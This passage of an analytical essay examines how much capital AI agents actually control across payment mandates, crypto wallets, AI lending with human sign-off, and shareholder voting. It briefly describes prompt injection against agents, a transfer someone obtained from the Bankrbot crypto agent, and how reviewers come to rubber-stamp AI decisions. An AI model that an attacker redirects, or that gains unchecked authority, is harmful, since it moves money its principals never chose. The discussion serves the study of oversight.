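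A mandate can also limit the sum left to an agent's discretion, as in currency hedging. Suppose an American company expects to receive €10 million in three months, worth $11 million at an exchange rate of $1.10. It can sign a forward contract, which fixes the rate in advance. If its policy is to hedge everything, the agent arranging the contracts has no discretion over how much to hedge. If the policy is to hedge at least half, the agent decides how much of the other €5 million to hedge. If the euro then fell by 10% to $0.99, leaving that half unhedged would cost the company $550,000.

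In this case the agent directs $5.5 million rather than $11 million, because the policy already requires it to hedge the other half. If the company required it to hedge at least 90%, the agent would direct $1.1 million, but it would still have a real choice over that amount. So a company can narrow an agent's control by making the available outcomes more alike, which removes discretion, or by reducing the sum the agent directs.

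An agent managing a crypto treasury, a stock of tokens held by a company or online organisation, usually has much more discretion. With $2 million, it might hold ether, lend it out or exchange it for stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. If ether fell by 40%, keeping all the money in ether rather than stablecoins would lose the organisation $800,000. The organisation can grant this power by adding the agent's key to a wallet program on a blockchain, and the program can limit how much the agent spends or whom it pays. The organisation can withdraw the power by removing the key, if it has kept the authority to do so. If the agent has the only key to an ordinary wallet, no bank or broker can cancel its access, and the organisation may have to rely on the agent to return the money.

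### From a signed instruction to a payment

A shopping agent can spend money only if a shop and a payment company accept its instructions. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a set of technical rules for this. The first version used an "intent mandate" for the user's rules and a "cart mandate" for the purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced version 0.2, which supports payments when the user isn't present, and handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the release to 28 April 2026.

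Version 0.2 has open and closed mandates. An open mandate contains the limits that the user signs in advance, so it is close to a mandate in the ordinary sense. A closed mandate authorises a single purchase. One pair of open and closed mandates covers the checkout, meaning what the agent buys, and another pair covers the payment.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of gold sneakers that cost $199. If the user isn't present at the time of purchase, it goes as follows:

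1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts the open mandates. In the sample, they name one type of shoe in one size, one pair, one shop and a maximum payment of $200.
2. A separate screen that no language model controls shows the user these terms. She confirms her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they expire after an hour.
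3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart at the shop, which returns a signed statement of the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. A digital fingerprint of the shop's statement ties them to this particular cart.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the user's card details. The company checks the $199 against the $200 limit and issues a payment token.
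6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the goods against the user's terms and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor checks the token, and the shop and processor then issue receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a purchase "direct" if the user is present and approves the finished cart herself, and "autonomous" if she is absent. Only an autonomous purchase can give the agent a control right. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the user's terms can ask her to return and confirm, which turns an autonomous purchase into a direct one.

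Even in the autonomous mode, the agent has hardly any discretion over the sneakers. The user has chosen the shoe, the size, the shop and the highest price, much as an investor sets the terms of a limit order. The agent has more discretion in the documentation's concert ticket example. The user asks for two tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000, and the agent has to decide which seats are near enough and whether they are worth $900 or $600. The standard terms in version 0.2 cover items, sellers, amounts and dates, among other things, but not nearness to a stage. Unless the user lists the acceptable seats or the developers define a new kind of term, the agent makes that judgement and no other company in the chain can check it.

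Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, similarly writes that such agents can decide "if, when, and how to transact" within the rules they receive. When and how are usually details of execution for someone buying a share, but a shopper's decision whether to buy at all may determine where the money goes.

The agent's power ends automatically when the mandate expires, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. An agent given an hour to spend up to $200 has a control right for at most that hour, and only if it has any discretion. A count of AI-directed capital taken at a single moment, such as midnight, might miss most such purchases.

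### Why a cap on each payment doesn't cap the total

A $200 limit applies to each payment, so an agent that can pay more than once may spend more than $200 in total. AP2 lets a user allow an agent to reuse a payment mandate on a schedule, such as daily or monthly, or on demand. Setting a maximum number of payments is optional, and the total budget is a separate limit. The table shows how much an agent could spend under the same $200 limit.

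| Other terms of the mandate | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| One payment | $200 |
| Monthly payments, no more than 12 | $2,400 |
| Daily payments for a year, no maximum number | $73,000 |
| Payments on demand, with a total budget of $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payments on demand, no maximum number or budget | No limit except the money or credit available |

An agent can spend at most its total budget or the cap on each payment times the number of payments its mandate allows, whichever is smaller. If the mandate limits neither the total nor the number of payments, the cap only determines how many payments the agent needs to spend a given sum. Under a $200 cap, for example, it could spend $10,000 in fifty payments, each of which would pass a check on the payment amount alone.

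To enforce a budget, AP2 requires whoever checks it to add each new payment to the amount the agent has already spent under that mandate. This total covers only one mandate, so a user who signs ten separate mandates of $200 has authorized up to $2,000 in spending, even if each shop checks its own mandate carefully. The rules for single-use mandates rely partly on the agent, which must not present a mandate again unless it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Card networks and other payment companies may reject overlapping uses, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

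The total matters because AP2's designers expect some agents to go wrong. The documentation treats prompt injection, in which outside text changes what a language model does, as infeasible to prevent, and it tells developers to regard every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent might choose a bad product, but the limits in the mandate would contain the damage if they were set well.

AI-directed capital on a given date is the agent's unspent budget or the account balance, whichever is smaller. An agent with $700 left of a $1,000 budget directs $700 if the account holds at least that much. Credit cards complicate this because the agent can commit money that its principal hasn't yet borrowed. It would be safer to record unused credit separately, since nobody has yet provided that capital.

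### Live payments and a small shop

Banks have begun to test these arrangements. Santander (2026) announced on 2 March that it and Mastercard had completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The payment ran on the bank's real payment infrastructure in a controlled environment. It used Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets agents start and complete payments for customers within predefined limits. The Paypers calls the transaction a pilot, not a commercial launch. In July, CaixaBank (2026) announced a similar payment with Visa that used real card data and shops' existing systems.

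These tests show that a regulated bank can process a payment that an agent starts. They are much weaker evidence that the agent controlled any money, because a person can choose every detail of a payment that an agent completes. The payment record may not show whether the agent had control either. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information.

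In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic gave a model much more freedom. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model had run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose what to stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder, while staff from the AI safety company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Newer models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025.

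Project Vend reverses the usual division of labour in trading, where people make the investment decision and software carries it out. The model running the shop couldn't restock the shelves itself, but it had a control right because the people who did were carrying out its decisions. Its control also lasted beyond each purchase. A shopping agent that buys sneakers loses control of the capital once the money goes to the seller and the shoes go to the user. When the model spent $100 on drinks, it still set their price and could sell them at a loss. The capital it controlled therefore included the value of the stock as well as the cash.

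### Money that moves when nobody chose to move it

Large sums can move without anyone exercising discretion. In late July 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, installed new trading software on seven servers but missed an eighth, where old code came back into use on 1 August. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order, Knight's system sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

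Knight's software had valid access to the market, and no person approved the individual trades. But it had no discretion, since anyone who knew which code was on each server could have worked out what the system would do. Nobody at Knight chose the positions either. The firm kept its control rights throughout but failed to use them until its staff stopped the system. Under the definition, none of this capital would count as AI-directed. That seems correct, but it shows that the measure doesn't track danger, because a simple program with broad access can lose more money than an agent with wide discretion and a small account.

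A language-model agent can also malfunction, for instance by ordering the same item a hundred times. Unlike Knight's software, it already had discretion under its mandate before the fault. The fault doesn't create or remove that control right, which still covers whatever sum the mandate allowed.

In May 2026 someone obtained a transfer from Bankrbot, a crypto agent linked to the chatbot Grok. If that person decided how much to send and where, they directed the transfer and Bankrbot only carried it out, even though two AI systems were involved. Software that carries out any instruction it receives from another system is more like a bank's payment system than a fund manager. Any discretion over the transfer would have belonged to Grok, if Grok chose it, or to the person who obtained it.

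That conclusion applies only to the one transfer. If a principal had given Bankrbot discretion over a wallet, the remaining balance would still count as AI-directed capital until someone revoked that discretion. An outsider briefly directing part of the wallet would be an odd reason to reclassify it permanently.

Milder forms of manipulation are harder to classify. A false review might lead a shopping agent to prefer one pair of headphones while the agent still compares several and chooses among them. The reviewer has then influenced the decision, as misleading advertising influences a human buyer, but hasn't directed the money. If the review leaves the agent with only one possible purchase, the reviewer has in effect made the choice. An outside observer may be unable to distinguish these cases. Cadena 3 reports that Binance can monitor an agent's trades but has limited ability to see whether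 bad information or manipulation influenced them.

### When the bank refuses the agent

In autumn 2026, some banks blocked AI agents that customers wanted to use with their accounts. Zhang and Xu's work on delegation rights describes the same conflict with an online shop instead of a bank.

An agent's mandate may not match its power to move money. An agent that finds a password can move money without a mandate, and a bank can block an agent that has one. If a customer authorises an agent to manage $30,000 at her bank and $20,000 at an exchange, but the bank refuses it access, the agent directs only $20,000. If the bank later allowed access, the agent would direct $50,000 without any new decision by the customer. A measure based only on the mandates that customers sign would therefore overstate AI-directed capital.

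A bank that blocks agents from making payments might still let them read balances or prepare payments for the customer to approve. An agent with either kind of access has no control right over the account, even if its advice shapes most of what the customer does. The block also does not give the bank control over how the customer spends her money, since she can still log in and make the same payment herself.

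## Credit decisions and human approval

A bank that blocks its customers' AI agents may still use AI to lend its own money. Whoever approves a loan decides who gets the lender's cash, how much, and at what price. In exchange, the lender receives a claim on that borrower. If it lends $100,000 for a year at 8%, it gets back $108,000 if the borrower repays in full, and perhaps $40,000 if the borrower goes bankrupt. Choosing among applicants is therefore an investment decision, much like choosing among bonds, and the power to make it is a control right over the lender's capital.

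A loan's size and interest rate also leave a lot of room for choice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that a Chinese lender approved for small businesses in 2024. An AI model recommended terms for each loan, and a loan officer set the final ones. On average, the model recommended a credit limit of about 127,000 yuan at 18.2% interest for 17 months, while the officers approved about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% for 25 months. If a borrower used the whole limit for a year, the lender would earn roughly 23,000 yuan in interest on either set of terms, but the officers' terms would put 27% more money at risk.

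### Three ways to divide the decision

That lender's staff assessed applications until 2020. An AI system then evaluated all of them without human intervention until mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

An AI system that decides alone usually does so within limits. The lender's managers might let it lend and pay out up to $10 million in total, and up to $200,000 to any one borrower, without asking anyone. A system that uses a credit model's number to approve applications and pay out money is an agent, but a model that only produces the number isn't. If the system only applies a scorecard that staff wrote, such as one that gives ten points for each year in business and approves anyone with sixty, it has no more discretion than a robo-adviser's formula. The Chinese lender's current model uses more than 20,000 variables to maximise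 expected profit under a 24% cap on interest rates. Nobody chose its answer for any particular applicant, so a system that acted alone on such answers would have discretion.

The capital an AI lender directs is the money it can still lend. If it has lent $7 million of its $10 million, and borrowers have repaid $500,000 that it may lend again, it directs $3.5 million. The other $6.5 million is in loans that it can't call back, unless its mandate also lets it sell them or change their terms. Once it approves a credit line, it can't lend the undrawn part elsewhere, and the borrower decides whether to use it. At the Chinese lender, borrowers draw on an approved line four times on average.

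Many lenders have the AI produce a score, usually an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, and leave the decision to staff. Staff do make the decision if they treat the score as one of several facts, but not when the lender's policy requires them to refuse everyone below a certain score.

The AI can also recommend a complete decision, including the amount, rate and term, for an officer to sign. Under the working definition, the AI is then only an adviser, provided that the officer really considers the application. An officer with hundreds of files and a button marked "accept" may not. (Investors who follow a proxy adviser's recommendations on every vote raise the same difficulty.)

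### When the signature is a formality

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent can choose one of several projects or none, and the projects look identical at first. The principal learns every project's payoff with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because she could easily pick something worse on her own. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

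The agent therefore decides in a fraction (1 − E)e of cases. Aghion and Tirole say he has real authority in those cases, even though the principal has formal authority in every case.

The same calculation works for a loan reviewer and an AI system. Suppose the reviewer independently examines 20% of the files and signs the rest unread, so E is 0.2. If the AI always has a recommendation, e is 1, and the AI has real authority over 80% of the files. The table also shows what happens if the AI has a recommendation for only 90% of them.

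| Case | Formula | AI always has a recommendation | AI has one for 90% of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer examines the file and decides | E | 20% | 20% |
| Reviewer accepts the AI's recommendation unread | (1 − E)e | 80% | 72% |
| Nobody has a view, so no loan | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0% | 8% |

The share of a lender's money over which an AI has real authority could serve as a weight in a measure of AI direction. If the lender has $10 million to lend and the AI has real authority over 80% of it, the weighted amount is $8 million. It seems best to keep this amount separate from money that an AI may lend without any human signature, because a reviewer could reduce the AI's real authority by examining more files, without anyone changing its mandate.

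Signing files unread can be perfectly sensible. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where B is the profit from her best choice, α is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's choice, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. She goes on checking until the cost of a little more checking reaches the expected gain, (1 − αe)B. Suppose the best decision on a file is worth $1,000 and the AI always has a recommendation. If following it earns 90% of the best profit on average, examining one more file gains the lender $100. If the AI improves and following it earns 98%, the gain falls to $20. A reviewer whose time costs $60 a file should examine files in the earlier situation and stop in the later one.

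Better AI can therefore gain real authority without anyone granting it more power. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar result by modeling people who work with AI. As the AI improves, people have less reason to make an effort, and the combined result may be worse than with a weaker AI.

A heavy workload also gives the AI more real authority. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal with many subordinates, for whom the effort of checking depends on how much she checks in total. If the AI always has a recommendation, the gain from examining a file doesn't depend on how many others are waiting, so the reviewer examines the same number whatever the workload. A reviewer who examines 40 files a day covers 20% of them when there are 200 and 5% when there are 800, so the AI's real authority rises from 80% to 95% even though the reviewer, the software and the rules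 are the same. Urgency also makes a principal more likely to accept a proposal unread, because checking delays the profit.

This loss of control has a benefit when the subordinates are human, because they put more work into their proposals if their superior is less likely to overrule them. For this reason, the best-run organisation in Aghion and Tirole's model always leaves its managers somewhat overloaded. A credit model produces the same recommendation whether or not anyone will read the file, so a lender that overloads its reviewers saves on salaries but doesn't get better proposals.

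Checking loans after the money has gone out is a weaker control than checking them before. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent act first and can reverse the agent's decision at a cost. She does so only when reversing it would save her more than it costs. A manager who would have refused a $50,000 loan beforehand may leave it in place if she expects to lose $2,000 on it and recovering the money would cost $3,000.

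### Where the 80% can mislead

The calculation assumes that a reviewer accepts whatever she hasn't examined. Aghion and Tirole get this result because, in their main case, even the agent's favourite project is no worse for the principal than doing nothing. They note that if some project would lose her money, the principal could refuse to approve anything until the agent showed her information that ruled out a loss. A lender can do the same, since loans can lose money and it can always refuse one. If its reviewers refuse every file they don't have time to examine, the AI has no real authority, but the lender may make few loans.

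A reviewer's decision on a file she examines may not reflect her own judgement, because she often sees the AI's recommendation before she reads anything else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score anchored on it, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. If a loan reviewer examines 20% of files but talks herself into the AI's answer on half of them, she independently decides 10% of all files and the AI in effect decides the other 90%.

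Counting applications also gives small and large requests equal weight. Suppose 1,000 applicants ask for $50 million in total, and the reviewer examines the 200 largest applications, which account for $30 million. The AI then has real authority over 80% of the applications but only 40% of the money. Since the aim is to measure capital, each application should be weighted by the amount requested.

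A reviewer might instead pick the riskiest files. If she would disagree with the AI on 50 of the 1,000 applications, and 45 of these are among the 200 she examines, reading the other 800 would change only five decisions. The AI still decides those 800, and it doesn't lose a control right because she would agree with it. But many of those files may be so clear that any competent lender would decide them the same way. The AI would then have little discretion over them, and the 80% figure would overstate its control.

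Human reviewers don't necessarily intervene in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If the AI selects the files for human review, it also has some control over what the reviewer examines and over the files she never sees.

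### What the law counts as a human decision

Data-protection law makes a similar distinction to protect applicants. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which can include refusing someone credit. If any signature were enough to make a decision human, lenders could avoid the article by paying someone to sign.

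The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a related way around Article 22 GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates credit scores, and banks decide whether to lend. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether SCHUFA was making automated decisions when it only passed on a score. The CJEU held that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the judgment, as reported in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a poor score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

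Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the judges were worried that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, an applicant might have no rights against the agency whose calculation had determined that decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

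Like Aghion and Tirole, the court looked beyond formal authority, but its test of whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score doesn't establish who has real authority. A bank's staff might examine every application thoroughly and still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because the score is accurate. The staff would have real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because they are informed. But a court that saw only the refusals could reasonably conclude that the bank draws strongly on the score.

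The power to refuse loans also differs from the power to approve them. Suppose a bank refuses the 300 of its 1,000 applicants who have poor scores, and its staff examine the other 700 and lend to 500. The score determines who can't have the money, but people still choose who gets it and on what terms. A measure of capital should therefore count the scoring system as having a power to block loans, like that of a keyholder whose signature a shared wallet always requires, and not as directing the whole loan book.

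The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with a more explicit test. The law now treats a decision as fully automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider the use of profiling in the decision, according to Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use*. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. She describes them as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

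The Act leaves the definition of "meaningful" largely to regulations and guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), says review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent.

The UK test concerns the taking of a decision, so it presumably applies to each loan separately. A lender whose reviewer examines 200 files and signs another 800 unread couldn't use the 200 to show human involvement in the rest. Counting the yes-or-no results across applicants would give something close to (1 − E)e.

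Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but it doesn't yet apply to them.

### How often people overrule the algorithm

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their subordinates. But a low count doesn't show whether a reviewer agreed with the recommendations or approved them unread. If an AI makes recommendations on 1,000 credit files, one reviewer might examine all of them and overrule ten. Another might examine 200, overrule ten and sign the other 800 unread. Both overrule the AI on 1% of files, but it has real authority over none of the files under the first reviewer and 80% of them under the second.

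Aghion and Tirole also warn that subordinates don't propose what they expect their superior to reject. Similarly, if a lender trains its model on its officers' past decisions, the model may learn to recommend what they would have approved. The officers would then overrule it less often, even though their judgement still shaped the outcomes.

Officers at the Chinese lender often approved loans the AI had recommended denying. Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.609 for the variable that records these approvals. Since their data contain only approved loans, this seems to mean that 61% of those loans, or about 11,260, went to applicants the AI would have refused. Officers rarely rejected an applicant the AI had approved, although they often changed the terms.

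The data don't include refused applications, so it is impossible to calculate how often officers accepted the AI's advice to deny. If they accepted it on another 11,260 applications, they overruled half of its denials. If they accepted it on 100,000, they overruled about a tenth. Chinese privacy rules stopped the lender from keeping the missing information.

The officers' working methods are better evidence of independent review. Officers made each decision after an online meeting with the applicant, which typically lasted about half an hour, and had to write down their reasons. For 17.6% of the loans, the officer asked for documents that the AI had already processed, such as financial statements. Chen and colleagues treat these requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, an unreasonable distrust of the AI, and associate them with lower profits. But the requests are also a sign that officers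 were checking for themselves, which is what matters for measuring control.

Professionals in a large European experiment also showed little deference. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken part in a task. In the banking version, they had received the equivalent of €4.30, which was then tripled, and chose how much to return. The professionals' pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

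One group of participants decided alone, a second received grades for applicants from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received grades from an AI that used both. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. Even when the AI strongly favoured an applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. That rate would be consistent with participants following the AI in a tenth of their choices and ignoring it in the rest, assuming that someone ignoring the AI would pick its favourite half the time.

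Even so, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and the discriminatory system's advice shifted their choices against women and Italians. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment is weak evidence of how bank officers would behave, because an officer sees many more applications and may have to explain to a manager why she departed from the recommendation.

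Laboratory studies of judicial decisions have also found limited deference. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, cites a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in 7% of cases. This figure can understate the advice's influence, because people have no reason to change a prediction that already matches it. If 80% of the predictions already matched, participants changed their minds in about a third of the remaining cases. The review also reports that later studies found frequent overrides.

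*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment with loan evaluators, suggests that the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. Tian Lu, who worked on the study, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of cases in which people corrected its mistakes. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see which factors had influenced the algorithm didn't disagree with it much more often than the others, but they chose better cases for disagreement, especially when its reasons seemed to contradict each other.

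### Testing the reviewers

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests testing more directly whether people are rubber-stamping an AI's decisions by sending them examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. A lender could mix made-up applications into a reviewer's normal files, each with an obviously bad recommendation, such as a large loan to a company whose accounts show it has stopped trading. The lender would have to make sure no money went out if the reviewer approved one.

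The share of planted files that the reviewer catches is roughly the share of files she examines multiplied by her chance of spotting a problem in a file she examines. Suppose she catches 10 out of 50, or 20%. If she would spot every problem on a proper reading, she examines about 20% of the files, and the AI has real authority over the other 80%. If she would miss one problem in five, she examines about 25%. The lender could estimate her chance of spotting a problem by giving her similar files with plenty of time and no recommendation attached.

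The test also has to include sound recommendations, because a reviewer who flagged a fifth of all files at random would catch about 20% of the planted ones without reading anything. To tell whether she is exercising judgement, the lender has to compare how often she flags bad files with how often she flags sound ones. Small tests are also imprecise. If she catches 10 of 50 planted files, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. For a lender with $10 million to lend, and assuming she would spot every problem she read, the AI's weighted share would be between $6.6 million and $9 million.

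Another approach is to change the AI's recommendation but not the application file. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a paper on college admissions, defines an expert's sensitivity to an algorithm by whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. A lender could show some reviewers an application with advice to approve it and others the same application with advice to refuse it. If 70% approve it in the first group and 20% in the second, the advice changed the decision for about half of the reviewers. The lender doesn't need to know the right decision, so it can use ordinary applications instead of obvious mistakes. But the result also includes reviewers who read the file carefully and gave the AI's opinion some weight, so it measures the AI's influence and may overstate its real authority.

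A commenter on Krueger's post objects that planted cases will mostly catch failures that people expect and can easily turn into a test. The test would also leave out institutional incentives, which can make oversight fail even when the reviewer notices the problem. The reviewer may keep quiet for fear of liability, or report the problem correctly and find that nobody acts in time.

The Chinese lender created such pressure with a large screen that showed officers one another's progress in real time, and officers approved 41% of the loans while they were lagging behind their colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers' training include cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and that overriding the AI should not hurt their careers when they have a speed target. A reviewer might do well in that training and still approve the same bad loan on a busy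 afternoon. To detect this, the lender would have to plant such cases in reviewers' normal work and follow each one until someone either stopped the payment or would have let it go through.

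## Voting shares on behalf of their owners

Loans and trades determine where capital goes, while shareholder votes help determine what a company does with capital it already has, for instance by electing directors or accepting a takeover. Most people who invest through funds never cast these votes themselves. When a saver invests in an index fund, the fund owns the shares and the saver owns part of the fund. The fund's manager usually decides how to vote, often after buying research from a proxy adviser, and a voting service delivers the instruction, or proxy, to the company's meeting.

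Vanguard lets investors in eligible funds choose a voting policy, which determines how the fund votes their portion of its shares (Vanguard, 2026). The option covers about $4 trillion of assets, and more than half a million investors have used it. Because investors choose a policy rather than individual votes, someone still has to apply the policy to each proposal.

A fund's votes can also be separated from its shares when it lends or sells them. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) explain that a fund normally can't vote shares it has lent out, because title passes to the borrower. When a fund sells shares, it may still have the votes if it held them on the record date, which a company sets before the meeting to determine who may vote. The fund would then be voting with no right to the shares' cash flows. The guidelines allow the firm to abstain in that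 case.

### Where an AI can enter

An AI system could summarise the proposals, recommend how to vote, apply the manager's policy, or cast the vote. This is attractive because voting at many meetings takes a lot of work. Goodwin (2026), who works for the voting technology company Tumelo, writes that a large investor may vote at six thousand or more meetings in a season, each requiring research, a policy and a defensible reason.

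Under the working definition, an AI that summarises proposals has no voting power, although a slanted summary could change many votes. An AI that recommends how to vote has none either, provided that a person considers the recommendation and decides. Casting the vote is usually mechanical. Software that sends "10,000 shares against" to the meeting because a manager typed it has no discretion.

Applying a policy is the difficult step because some policies leave more to judgment than others. A policy might require a vote against any director who attended fewer than 75% of board meetings. Anyone with the attendance figures can work out the vote, so software that applies this policy has no discretion. Another policy might require a vote against "excessive" executive pay. If an AI system decides that $40 million is excessive at one company and reasonable at another, and its decisions are submitted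 as votes without anyone reviewing them, the system meets all four conditions. It then has voting power in the functional sense of Rule 13d-3, but no investment power unless it can also sell the shares.

A senior US regulator has encouraged investment managers to use AI agents to recommend votes. In January 2026, Brian Daly, who directs the Division of Investment Management at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked an audience of lawyers to imagine an agent that assesses hundreds of company documents against a manager's stated values and recommends how to vote. ESG Dive reports that he wanted managers to train such agents and oversee their output. Daly also said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). Managers who followed this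 advice would keep the voting power.

### Influence without shares

Proxy advisers are a human precedent for an AI that recommends votes. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026) traces their rise to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of managing its assets. The SEC took up the idea in a 2003 rule for investment managers, and managers came to vote on almost everything. Few had the staff to study thousands of meetings, so they bought research from proxy advisers, who later sold services that handled the whole process, including recommendations. Daly says this gave the advisers influence over companies "without having to buy a single share of stock".

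Daly was criticising the advisers a month after President Trump ordered regulators to increase their oversight of them. The two largest firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, deny wrongdoing. But the description of their position is accurate whether or not their advice is good. An adviser has no claim on the dividends of the companies it assesses, so its wedge equals whatever control it has over votes.

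A proxy adviser's control depends on how its clients use the advice. A manager who instructs a voting service to follow the adviser on every item has handed the adviser the voting power. By some estimates, ISS and Glass Lewis have about 90% of the market, and their recommendations can shift voting results by significant margins, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. Market share is a poor guide to how many clients follow the advice automatically, because it counts everyone who buys it.

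Votes on environmental proposals give a rough estimate of how much the proxy advisor ISS influences shareholders. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* cites figures from Georgeson, a firm that collects voting data. In 2025, the share of these proposals that ISS supported fell from 61% to 15%, and average shareholder support fell from 21% to 15%. If the change in ISS's recommendations caused the entire fall in shareholder support, its backing added about 13 percentage points to a proposal's support, because losing 13 points on 46% of proposals lowers the average by 6. That would be a large effect for a firm with no shares, but most votes still wouldn't depend on ISS.

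The estimate is uncertain. The number of environmental proposals also fell, from 173 to 133, so shareholders weren't voting on the same things in both years. Glass Lewis became less supportive too. Fund managers faced the same political pressure as the advisers, so some might have changed their votes anyway. Separating these explanations would require records of how individual funds voted and what advice each one received.

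### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said in an internal memo that it would stop relying on proxy advisers for US votes and use an AI tool called Proxy IQ. Torrenzano (2026) wrote in a Fortune opinion piece, *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, that the firm would now "rely solely" on an AI-driven voting platform. The headline of Bloomberg's *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* suggests the same, but the article describes a tool that will assist with voting and help manage the votes.

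In the passage that The Daily Upside quotes, the memo more modestly says that Proxy IQ "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data" from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The article adds that portfolio managers use the data to guide their votes. Saini (2026), in *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, a Reuters report based on the memo, says the firm no longer needs outsiders to collect data or recommend votes. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, also based on the memo, says the tool will cover all aspects of the US voting process. EIN Presswire's *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the tool will give portfolio managers recommendations. These accounts do not make clear how much of the work the tool does, but none reports that it decides votes.

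The firm's voting guidelines of April 2026 assign the decisions to people. Their account of the voting process, which mentions neither Proxy IQ nor AI, makes an employee called the proxy administrator responsible for votes, together with the stewardship and portfolio teams. It divides the votes roughly as follows:

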